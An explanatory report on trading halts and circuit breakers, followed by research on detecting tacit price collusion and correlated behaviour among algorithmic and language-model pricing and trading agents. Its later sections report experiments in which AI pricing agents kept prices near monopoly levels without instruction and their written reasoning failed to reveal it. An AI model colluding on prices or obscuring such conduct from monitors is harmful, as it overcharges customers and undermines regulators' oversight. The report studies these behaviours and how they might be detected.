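On 6 December 2026 the main American exchanges began trading overnight. Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026) reports that they now close for only one hour on weekdays, from 8 to 9 p.m. The protection provided by automatic trading halts varies a lot over the other 23 hours.

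| New York time | Limits on a single share | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 5% for most large companies (10% in the last 25 minutes), 10% for most others, with automatic pauses | After falls of 7%, 13% and 20% |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | None under the LULD plan | None |
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | 20% or more, without automatic pauses | None |
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | None under the LULD plan | None |

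The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out overnight price bands that stay fixed all night. The lower band is 20% below the day's closing price or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closed at $100 and last sold for $97, it could trade between $77.60 and $120. The listing exchange may halt a share if orders keep arriving outside the bands, but someone has to decide to do so. A halted share stays closed for the rest of the night.

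Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of the total between April and June 2026, so these limits have affected few people so far. But the order book is usually thinnest at night, so that is when a modest order can move the price furthest. The SEC calls the arrangement a first step, and the exchanges will propose permanent rules once they have data. The bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to companies' morning announcements.

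### A thousand pauses in one morning

LULD had its first large test on Monday 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in Asia. Many investors had left instructions to sell if prices dropped, and brokers' programs turned these into orders to sell at any price. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a review for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), reports 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, accounted for 1,061 of that day's pauses.

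Each pause followed the rules, but together they made the funds hard to price. A market maker normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares the fund holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If trading stops in the fund or in some of those shares, the market maker can't make both trades and may not know what the fund is worth. The pauses were therefore a case of emergent harm themselves, caused by interactions between safeguards rather than between trading programs.

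The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. In two, the gap between the best bid and the best offer was about six times its usual width. Trading in the third, run by iShares, paused twice, and between the pauses its gap was more than 250 times the average. News about the companies can't explain the difference, since all three funds follow the same index. But the comparison doesn't show whether the first pause drove market makers away or their earlier departure caused the pause.

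The pauses also slowed the recovery. At the time, the bands were twice their normal width until 9:45, so a large company's shares could fall 10% before reaching a limit but could later rise only 5% before reaching another. More than 60% of the pauses came as prices were rising, and 88% of those came after the bands narrowed. One market maker described the pattern to Wilson and colleagues as "elevator down" and "stairs up". The exchanges have since stopped doubling the bands at the opening. The ICI, a trade body for investment funds, blamed the lack of a common procedure for reopening shares. The later rule on waiting for the listing exchange partly addresses this.

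Meanwhile, the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip, because the index that triggers it was based partly on old prices. The index took each share's price from its listing exchange, and by 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. According to the summary of an SEC research note, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the published index fell by no more than 5.2%. Up-to-date prices for the same shares implied a fall of about 8%, enough for a halt.

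### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also encourage the selling that the halt is meant to prevent. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund manager expects trading to stop for the day when the fall reaches 7%. She would otherwise keep her shares, but she sells now because she may be unable to sell until tomorrow if she waits. When others do the same, their sales trigger the halt. This is called the magnet effect, and it should be strongest when the halt is long, the limit is close and there is nowhere else to trade.

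China's market-wide trading halt took effect in January 2016. Exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it fell 5% in about 13 minutes, then reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, so the market was open for only about 15 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

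The Chinese rule detected both falls immediately, but its response may well have made them worse. Fear of the second halt is a natural explanation for how fast traders sold after the first. But there was also bad news about the Chinese economy and currency that week, and two days of trading are too few to separate the two causes.

The American halt of October 1997 followed a similar course. After a half-hour break, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second limit, which closed the market for the day. People in the industry later thought that setting the two limits so close together, and closing the market early at the second, may have added to the selling.

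#### March 2020

The best evidence against a magnet effect comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the 7% limit stopped American trading four times.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the index | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

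The index fell further after every halt but never as far as the second limit at 13%. On 11 March it fell just over 6%, short of the first limit at 7%, and then rose. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the evidence does not support a magnet effect at either limit.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was weak. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to see the index nearing the limit and rush to sell. The index declined slowly only on 18 March, over about two hours. A 15-minute break also gives traders much less reason to hurry than the loss of a whole trading day, and the group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which the index has never reached. The Chinese and American results are compatible if the effect depends on the design of the limits. China's second limit was two percentage points below its first and ended the day's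 trading, while the American one is six points below the first and stops trading for another 15 minutes.

Fear of a halt can also deter buyers. Market makers told Wilson and colleagues that they had bought less on 24 August 2015 partly because the index was close to the 7% fall that triggers a halt, which might have left them holding shares for longer than expected. Missing bids can lower the price as much as extra sales do, and they are harder to find in the order data.

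During the market-wide halts of March 2020, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found that prices soon became steadier after reopening and judged that the halts had calmed the market. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, is slightly less favourable. It reports that volatility and the gap between bids and offers rose immediately after reopening, but that trading volume also increased, with more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest.

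These findings are consistent if the first minutes were rough and the later ones calmer. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, also reports a favourable result, but exchanges were judging their own circuit breakers, as they were in the Working Group. Because the halts covered every American share, researchers have none that kept trading to use as a comparison. At the least, each halt gave people 15 minutes to read the news, check their positions and decide what to do.

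### Selling that moves elsewhere

During a halt, people who still want to sell may do so in any related market that is open. A pause in trading one share applies to all American venues, but futures have their own rules. In 2010, trading in E-mini stock index futures paused for five seconds while many shares kept falling.

In March 2020, CME, the Chicago futures exchange, learned of each halt in share trading on a conference call, and its staff stopped the index futures by hand about a minute later. Some 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the meantime. The American options exchanges stopped automatically but still had to cancel about 5,000 late trades.

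Overnight, selling may have moved the other way, from the futures to funds that track the index. Before three of the four halts, the E-mini had fallen to its own overnight limit of 5%, below which nobody could trade it. On those mornings SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, moved within a range of 8% to 10% before the opening. On the morning of 18 March, when the futures had not hit their limit, the range was 4.5%. Sellers switching from the futures to the fund could explain the difference, but so could the worse news on those three mornings. CME has since widened the limit to 7%, and after a market-wide halt it reopens index futures five minutes before shares, so that traders have a price to go by. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver also calls for coordinated halts before the opening.

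#### Crypto without a common halt

Crypto exchanges have no shared trading halt. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed that afternoon, New York time. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth and many smaller coins lost over half their value, with much of the decline occurring within an hour. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, reported no more than one liquidation a second.

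A liquidation is a forced sale. On many exchanges, a trader with $1,000 can control $10,000 of Bitcoin, but a 10% fall then wipes out the whole $1,000, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price further, which may trigger the next trader's liquidation and lead to another selling cascade. The exchanges' programs detect each endangered account almost immediately, but the sales they make in response add to the fall.

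Prices also differed widely between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to stay at $1, fell to about $0.65 on Binance while trading close to $1 elsewhere. Binance valued some customers' collateral at its own price, so it liquidated accounts that would have stayed open on another exchange. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. LULD avoids this error by averaging trades from all venues, which is possible because American exchanges must share their data.

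A common halt might have given traders time to add collateral and buyers time to return, though there is no similar day with a halt for comparison. One exchange could not have achieved this alone, because its customers could not have closed their positions while the price kept moving elsewhere, and traders who expected the halt might have left early (the magnet effect). A common halt would need agreement among dozens of competing companies in different countries, and some crypto trading runs on blockchains that no single company controls.

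### Harms that trip no halt

Some price drops are too quick or too small to trigger a halt. On average, the mini flash crashes that Golub and colleagues studied moved the price only about halfway to a large company's price band, in less than half a second. LULD would not protect someone who sold at the bottom of such a crash.

A steady fall can also avoid triggering a pause. If a large company's shares lost 1% a minute, the reference price, a five-minute average, would fall with them, and the share price would never be more than about 3.5% below it. The shares could lose a quarter of their value in half an hour without a pause. The market-wide rule measures falls from the previous close, so a large enough fall would trigger it even if it were steady. But the rule applies only to falls in the whole index within one day, so it would miss a bubble, a month-long decline or the collapse of a few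 companies.

Spoofing can be profitable even if it moves a price by only a few cents, which is usually too little to trigger a halt. Agents that share a model may trade alike for years before something makes them all sell, and a halt comes only after the selling starts. The halt also stops every trader, including those who want to buy. Stopping only the source of the trouble, such as the faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, requires a kill switch.

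Online shops and bank deposits have no exchange that could halt trading. Even on an exchange, a circuit breaker would not detect tacit collusion. Sellers could keep a price 10% above the competitive level for two years without ever moving it by more than 1% in a day, and a 15-minute halt would not lower it.

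## Detecting collusion between pricing and trading agents

To detect tacit collusion, a monitor has to compare the actual price with a competitive price that it can't observe. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated markets, where researchers can calculate that price exactly.

### How high prices arise without an agreement

The usual test market comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and they set their prices at the same moment, round after round. If 100 customers arrive in each round, seller A sells

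q = 100 × e^((2 − a)/0.25) / [e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1]

units, where a is A's price and b is B's. The 1 at the end accounts for customers who buy nothing. The competitive price is $1.47, at which neither seller could earn more in that round by changing its price alone. A single owner of both businesses would charge $1.93.

| A's price | B's price | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
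|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.2 | $20.0 |

If both charge $1.93, A can gain about $7 in one round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if B responds by dropping to the competitive price, and A has to follow, A earns about $11 less in every later round than it did at $1.93. Economists call B's response punishment, and even a brief punishment can deter A from cutting its price. Suppose each round's profit counts 5% less than the previous round's. Staying at $1.93 is then worth $675 to A in total, while cutting the price, spending two rounds at competitive prices and returning to $1.93 is worth $661.

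Calvano and colleagues gave the pricing to two programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Such a program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for each price in each situation, which here means the prices of the previous round. After every round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit in this round + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

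The weight α sets how much a new experience counts, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random, less often over time.

Suppose both programs charge high prices and one tries a lower price. If the other's table gives a low price the highest value after a rival's cut, the first program earns one high profit and then several low ones. Its estimate of the value of cutting falls, and it returns to the high price. Nobody programmed this response to price cuts, and the programs exchanged nothing except prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price after training, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

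Training the pricing programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds, or centuries at one price a day. Lee (2026) explains in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that economists disagree about what the programs learned. Some see tacit collusion, while others think such programs can simply stop trying other prices too early. Customers pay the same in both cases, but a monitor that looks for retaliation against price cuts would detect only tacit collusion.

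### The collusion index

Researchers measure the result with the collusion index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. In a simulation, both profit levels can be calculated from the demand formula and the costs. In a real market, a competition authority has to estimate them, and its conclusion can depend heavily on those estimates.

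Suppose a seller makes $130,000 a month. The authority estimates that the seller would make $100,000 under competition and $150,000 under monopoly, so the index is 30/50, or 0.6. The authority then finds that it has underestimated the rivals' costs. With higher costs, they could not have undercut the seller as far, so the seller would have made $120,000 even under competition. If the other two figures stay the same, the index falls to 10/30, or 0.33. Lee classes a market as near-monopoly from 0.6 upwards and as partly collusive between 0.15 and 0.6, so the correction moves this market from near-monopoly to partly collusive, although the seller has done nothing different. If the competitive profit were $130,000, the index would be zero and would show no sign of collusion.

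Some studies use prices instead of profits in the formula. The two versions usually give similar results, but they differ when prices rise above the monopoly level, because so many customers leave that profits fall. The profit index can then be low even though prices are very high.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation, retaliation, the demand formula or the fact that the competitor was a program.

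Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other said that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. The first version brought profits close to those of a monopoly. The second led to an average price of $1.69 and a profit of about $28.6 per seller, which gives an index of roughly 0.55. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should have made future punishment matter less, but the average price barely changed. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, and the average price was about $1.79, or 0.7 on the price version of the index.

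In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, 29% ended above the competitive price. In seven runs with the first version, Garra added a warning that the market was monitored. This lowered the price index from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

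Lee's experiment had four sellers, which should make collusion harder because each seller has more rivals that might undercut it. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of models. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. The table shows averages from the last 50 rounds for six of the combinations.

| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Index from profits | Index from prices | Runs in which prices settled |
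|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 1.33 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 1.78 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets had the highest prices and the lowest profit index, so an authority that looked only at profits might have called them highly competitive. Using different models did not reliably protect customers either, since sellers made more profit with a mixture of Gemini and Claude than with just one of the two.

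Lee's agents also kept prices high with little punishment. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. They lowered their prices for up to 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting. Gemini agents then answered only 22% of new undercuts with a cut of their own, and Claude agents 18%. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning off or at the minimum, so these rates may not hold for stronger models. But if shops' agents behaved this way and changed prices every hour, prices would settle at a high level within about a day.

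#### What the agents write

Language models write out plans, which a monitor could read. To test whether the plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 3.9 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The plans therefore influence prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so a search for the phrase would have found little.

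Searching agents' notes for words about collusion could mislead. Across all of Lee's markets, such words appeared in 34% of DeepSeek agents' notes, 21% of Claude agents' and 0.1% of GPT agents', although markets run by DeepSeek alone were much closer to competition than those run by Claude alone or GPT alone. Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that an agent's written reasoning is not a sufficient check for collusion. Asking the agent directly is no better. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it would not.

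### Agents that trade on the same information

In financial markets, traders can collude by trading less than they would if they competed. Suppose two funds learn that a share is worth more than its price. Each wants to buy, but each fund's purchases push the price up and reduce the profit for both. If they acted as one, they would buy less and earn more. The price would then reflect their information less accurately, and the people selling to them would get a lower price.

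Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated this situation with two Q-learning programs that know the asset's value. Others in the market trade at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total of the orders. Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions. The programs earned more than competitive profits at every level of random trading, but the reasons differed by level.

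With little random trading, the price shows fairly clearly whether somebody has traded too much, and the programs learned to punish excessive trading. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order to the market. An order 0.25% the size of a program's usual order had no effect. When the order was 2.5% or more, both programs traded aggressively in the next round and somewhat less so in the one after. The average index was about 0.75, but it fell to zero when they hid the previous price from the programs.

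With a lot of random trading, the programs had no such strategy but still made high profits. A program that tries a large order may lose heavily because random orders happen to move the price against it. It then records a very low estimate of the profit from large orders and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays too low. After enough such losses, only cautious strategies remain. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

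In this market, an index of 0.75 corresponded to profits only about 10% above the competitive level, so even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% more than competing firms. An authority that underestimated the competitive profit by a tenth could therefore see strong collusion where there was none.

The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At 1,000 rounds a second during trading hours, that would take from one day to more than eight years, but a firm could train the programs in a simulator before trading. All the programs also used the same algorithm and settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm can't distinguish an experiment from real trading. This answers one common objection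 to laboratory studies, but it doesn't show that real markets, with many more traders and constantly changing programs, are similar enough to the simulated one.

#### Agents that plan ahead

The programs described so far react to the last round. A second paper by the three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives the programs some ability to anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the work in October. The programs target positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

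According to Goldstein, the programs learn to respond to a real increase in an asset's value by buying together and pushing the price well above that value. The positive-feedback investors then buy too, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back. The programs coordinate this without communicating. According to the abstract on Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* page, the market also contains arbitrageurs, traders who would normally correct such a price, but limits on what they can do prevent them from doing so.

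This sort of manipulation would be more visible than cautious trading because it produces a large rise and fall in price. But the rise begins with real good news, and ordinary investors often overreact to news, which can produce a similar pattern. A monitor would need records that identify the traders, such as the CAT, to see whether the same few accounts bought early and sold near the top each time.

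### Screening prices

There are three main ways to look for collusion in data. The times in the table come from the examples below.

| Method | Data needed | Time needed | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and variance screen | Prices, preferably with costs and demand | About 10 weeks of weekly prices for a large change | Higher costs, strong demand, steady costs |
| Punishment test | Every seller's prices, in order | Thousands of rounds in one market, or hours with copies of the programs | Ordinary competition |
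| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and costs, with some trials of other prices | About 2,000 rounds | Misjudged costs, a poor pricing program |

A price screen flags prices that have risen without a matching rise in costs. A variance screen flags prices that have become unusually steady, because colluding sellers tend to avoid changes that a rival might mistake for an undercut. Both can run on public prices alone, so an authority can use them before it opens a case.

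Suppose a monitor collects one price a week for each product and uses CUSUM, the running-total method, set to give one false alarm per 1,000 readings. It would detect a price rise of one standard deviation in about 10 weeks, or longer if each week's price resembles the last. A single product would trigger a false alarm about every 19 years, but 10,000 products would trigger 10 a week. Since collusion is presumably rare, most of the monitor's alarms would be false.

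Higher fuel costs or a surge in demand can raise every seller's prices together, so the monitor has to adjust for them. Steady prices are just as ambiguous, since costs may have been steady or sellers may find changing prices a nuisance.

In Lee's markets, a variance screen would have produced both false alarms and misses. Prices settled in 14 of the 20 DeepSeek markets, but 10 of the 20 ended near the competitive level. Prices never settled in the GPT markets, although 14 of them drifted far above the monopoly price. A price screen might also have failed, because the agents started high. If agents have set a product's prices since its launch, the monitor has no competitive period to use as a baseline.

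### Testing for punishment

The second method looks at what happens after a price cut. Fish and colleagues fitted this equation to their agents' prices:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

A positive δ means that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's, and a large γ means that the effect persists. With the first version of the instructions, δ was 0.103 and γ was 0.484. If a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent would therefore tend to cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and by a total of about 2 cents if the rival's price stayed low. With the second version, which led to lower prices, δ was 0.022. Fish and colleagues consider these results consistent with agents punishing price cuts, and punishing them more where prices were higher.

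Ordinary competition also produces this sign. In this market, a seller that cared only about the current round would respond to a rival's 10-cent cut from the competitive price by lowering its own price about 4 cents, because some of its customers would otherwise leave. In Garra's results, the immediate response was about twice as strong with the second version of the instructions (a δ of 0.165 against 0.077), even though most of those runs ended below the competitive price.

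A seller that is punishing a rival's price cut, rather than competing, goes below the price that would earn it the most in that round, and later both prices climb back to the old high level. The clearest way to see this is to make one seller's program cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. An authority with working copies of all the sellers' programs could run this test in hours. Without them, it has to wait for cuts to happen, and they are rare when collusion is successful.

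The equation also requires a lot of data. Fish and colleagues had 2,100 observations for each version, from 21 separate markets, and the result for the first version was still only moderately certain. An authority studying a single market would need about 4,200 rounds to collect that many observations. This would take 175 days if prices change hourly and more than 11 years if they change daily.

Even a perfect test for punishment would miss collusion that doesn't depend on it. Lee's agents mostly ignored late undercuts, and Dou and colleagues' programs had no punishment strategy when random trading was heavy.

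### Auditing for regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed asking whether a seller has passed up profits that a competitive seller would have taken. The auditor goes through the seller's own records and, for each price it charged, looks for a replacement that would have earned more in the same rounds, with the rivals' prices left as they were. The average extra profit is the regret:

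regret at price p = average of (profit at the best replacement price − actual profit), over the rounds at price p

When both sellers charge the competitive price of $1.47, neither could have earned more by charging a different price, so regret is zero. If both charge $1.93, each earns $33.70 but could have earned $41.20 by charging $1.66, a regret of $7.50 a round. A good pricing program would eventually have found a gain that large, unless it had learned that taking it leads to losses afterwards. Low regret therefore supports a seller's claim that it competes.

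To calculate regret, the auditor must know how much the seller would have sold at prices it seldom charged. The most direct evidence comes from occasional trials of those prices. If customers decide independently, 20 trials at $1.66 are plenty to establish a gain of $7. A seller that charges $1.66 in one round out of 100 takes 2,000 rounds to produce 20 trials, which is about 12 weeks if it sets prices hourly and five and a half years if it sets them daily.

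The audit is as sensitive to costs as the collusion index is. If each unit costs the seller $1.53 instead of $1, then $1.93 is its best response to a rival charging $1.93, and the regret disappears. Sellers know their costs much better than an authority does, and they have a reason to exaggerate them. High regret can also come from a program that is still learning or isn't very good.

That last weakness is partly a strength, because the over-cautious trading programs and Lee's GPT agents both passed up profits and so should fail a regret audit, even though a test for punishment would find nothing. It is less clear whether anyone should penalise a seller for running a bad program, since competition law generally requires an agreement. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also shows that audits of one agent at a time can miss coordination between agents, a problem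 that better data on each seller would not solve.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), in which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations. Few retail markets are easier to monitor, because stations have to report their price changes to a central database and wholesale fuel prices give a good indication of their costs. But the researchers had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals.

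In places with two competing fuel stations, profit margins rose only after both had adopted the pricing software. Higher fuel costs can't easily explain this, because they would also have affected places where only one station had adopted it. Better price-setting by the software can't easily explain it either, because a single adopter would then have gained too.

The increase took about a year to appear. This delay is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, although the researchers could not inspect the software and some of their guesses about who used it may be wrong. The language-model agents were far faster, reaching high prices within 30 rounds. An authority that checked margins six months after adoption would have found no increase, and one that began collecting data two years after adoption would have seen high, stable margins but had no earlier data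 for comparison.

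## Detecting that many agents will react alike

Pricing programs that collude have to respond to one another, but agents can also move a market together without responding to each other at all, because they depend on the same model, use the same data feed or pursue the same objective.

### What the agents share

Suppose 1,000 agents each manage one customer's savings. If they all run on the same language model, they may all misread the same headline. If they run on different models but buy the same data feed, a wrong figure in the feed reaches all of them.

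A shared objective can also make agents react alike. Agents instructed to keep a portfolio's volatility below a limit will all sell when volatility doubles, whatever model they use or predictions they make about the shares. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, compares this to October 1987, when investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with formulas that sold as prices fell.

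Using several vendors may not protect against shared errors. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that different vendors' products can use the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other firms build on. An error in that model reaches the customers of every vendor that uses it.

### The effective number of independent agents

Let each agent's net purchases in a period have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of agents. A ρ of 0 means that agents' trades have no overall tendency to go together, and a ρ of 1 means that they all move in step. The variance of the total for N agents is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which average ρσ²:

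variance of total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average agent's purchases:

variance of average = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n independent agents, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent agents, n, is much smaller than the actual number even when the correlation between any two agents' purchases, ρ, is low. With 1,000 agents and a ρ of 0.05, n is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. If each agent's purchases have a standard deviation of 100 shares, the total for 1,000 independent agents has a standard deviation of about 3,200 shares. With ρ at 0.05, it is about 22,600 shares, seven times as much, although any two agents would look almost unrelated.

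More agents don't add much diversity. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so a million agents with the same correlation would still count as about 20 independent agents.

Experiments with language models have found correlations much higher than 0.05. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. It removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small models get the same quiz questions wrong. The table converts the correlations from both papers into effective numbers.

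| Agents | Average correlation | Effective number among 10 | Effective number among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Seven models (Ross and colleagues) | 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In Begin and colleagues' simulated prediction markets, 40 copies of one model were no more accurate than five. The questions tested popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how correlated the copies' errors are, and wrong answers to quiz questions are only indirect evidence of how agents would trade shares.

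Mixing models from different companies reduced the correlation in that study, but much of it remained. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek, which come from three different companies. Ross and colleagues found that correlation rose with the models' general ability and that sharing a provider made no significant difference. They could have missed a modest effect, because few of their 21 model pairs shared a provider. But a much larger survey by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), also found that errors were most strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models, even across providers. If every firm buys the best model available, the market may become less diverse even if the number of suppliers stays the same.

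### Finding a weak correlation

A correlation of 0.05 is very hard to find in one pair of agents. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time, a monitor needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 3,100 observations

With one observation per trading day, that takes more than 12 years.

Pooling the agents' trades makes correlation far easier to detect than examining a single pair. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and the monitor can test them all together. It divides each agent's net purchases by that agent's usual standard deviation, so that each has a variance of 1, and then adds up the results. If the agents are independent, the total has a variance of 1,000. If the correlation ρ between each pair is 0.05, the variance is 50,950, because individual quirks mostly cancel out while the shared part accumulates. With normally distributed trades,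 two daily totals would give a 94% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Measuring the correlation accurately takes longer. Kohli shows that the relative error of the estimated effective number is about √(2/T), where T is the number of periods. Reducing the error to about 10% therefore takes 200 periods. Observing more agents doesn't shorten this, because every pair of agents is observed over the same periods.

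The monitor also needs to know whose trades to add up. The Consolidated Audit Trail doesn't show which customers use AI agents. In Kohli's proposed system, each investment platform would add up its own clients' standardised trades, and the supervisor would receive only the combined total, with random noise added to protect privacy. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting tested, the noise changed the estimated effective number by 0.2% in the median case.

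Even an accurate estimate of how similarly agents act can mislead, because they may buy together when they have all correctly understood good news. Ross and colleagues could remove the similarity due to correct understanding because they had set the asset's true value themselves, but nobody knows the true value of a real share. A monitor could perhaps compare the agents with human traders on the same days.

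An average can also hide a cluster. If 224 of the 1,000 agents always trade identically and the other 776 are independent, the average correlation is again 0.05. A supervisor would want to contact the supplier behind those 224 agents, but if the correlation were spread evenly, there might be no single supplier to contact. The monitor needs separate totals for each model to tell the two cases apart.

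### Why calm markets reveal so little

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has an instruction to sell everything once its customer has lost 15%. Until losses reach that level, the instruction triggers no trades, so the measured correlation between the agents' trades could be zero. Even ten years of data from calm markets would not reveal the shared instruction.

Correlations between shares also change with market conditions. Kohli examined 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and found that the average correlation between their shares' daily returns was 0.18 in the calmer half of the period and 0.48 in the most volatile tenth. These figures describe share prices, but if agents' trades were equally correlated, 1,000 agents would be equivalent to about 5.5 independent ones in the calmer half and 2.1 in the most volatile tenth.

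Monitors therefore have to estimate the correlation under stress from stressed days only. If one trading day in a hundred counts as stressed, collecting 200 stressed days takes about 80 years. Collecting eight would take about three years, by which time many firms would have replaced their models, and the estimate would still have an error of roughly 50%, or more if all eight days came from the same crisis.

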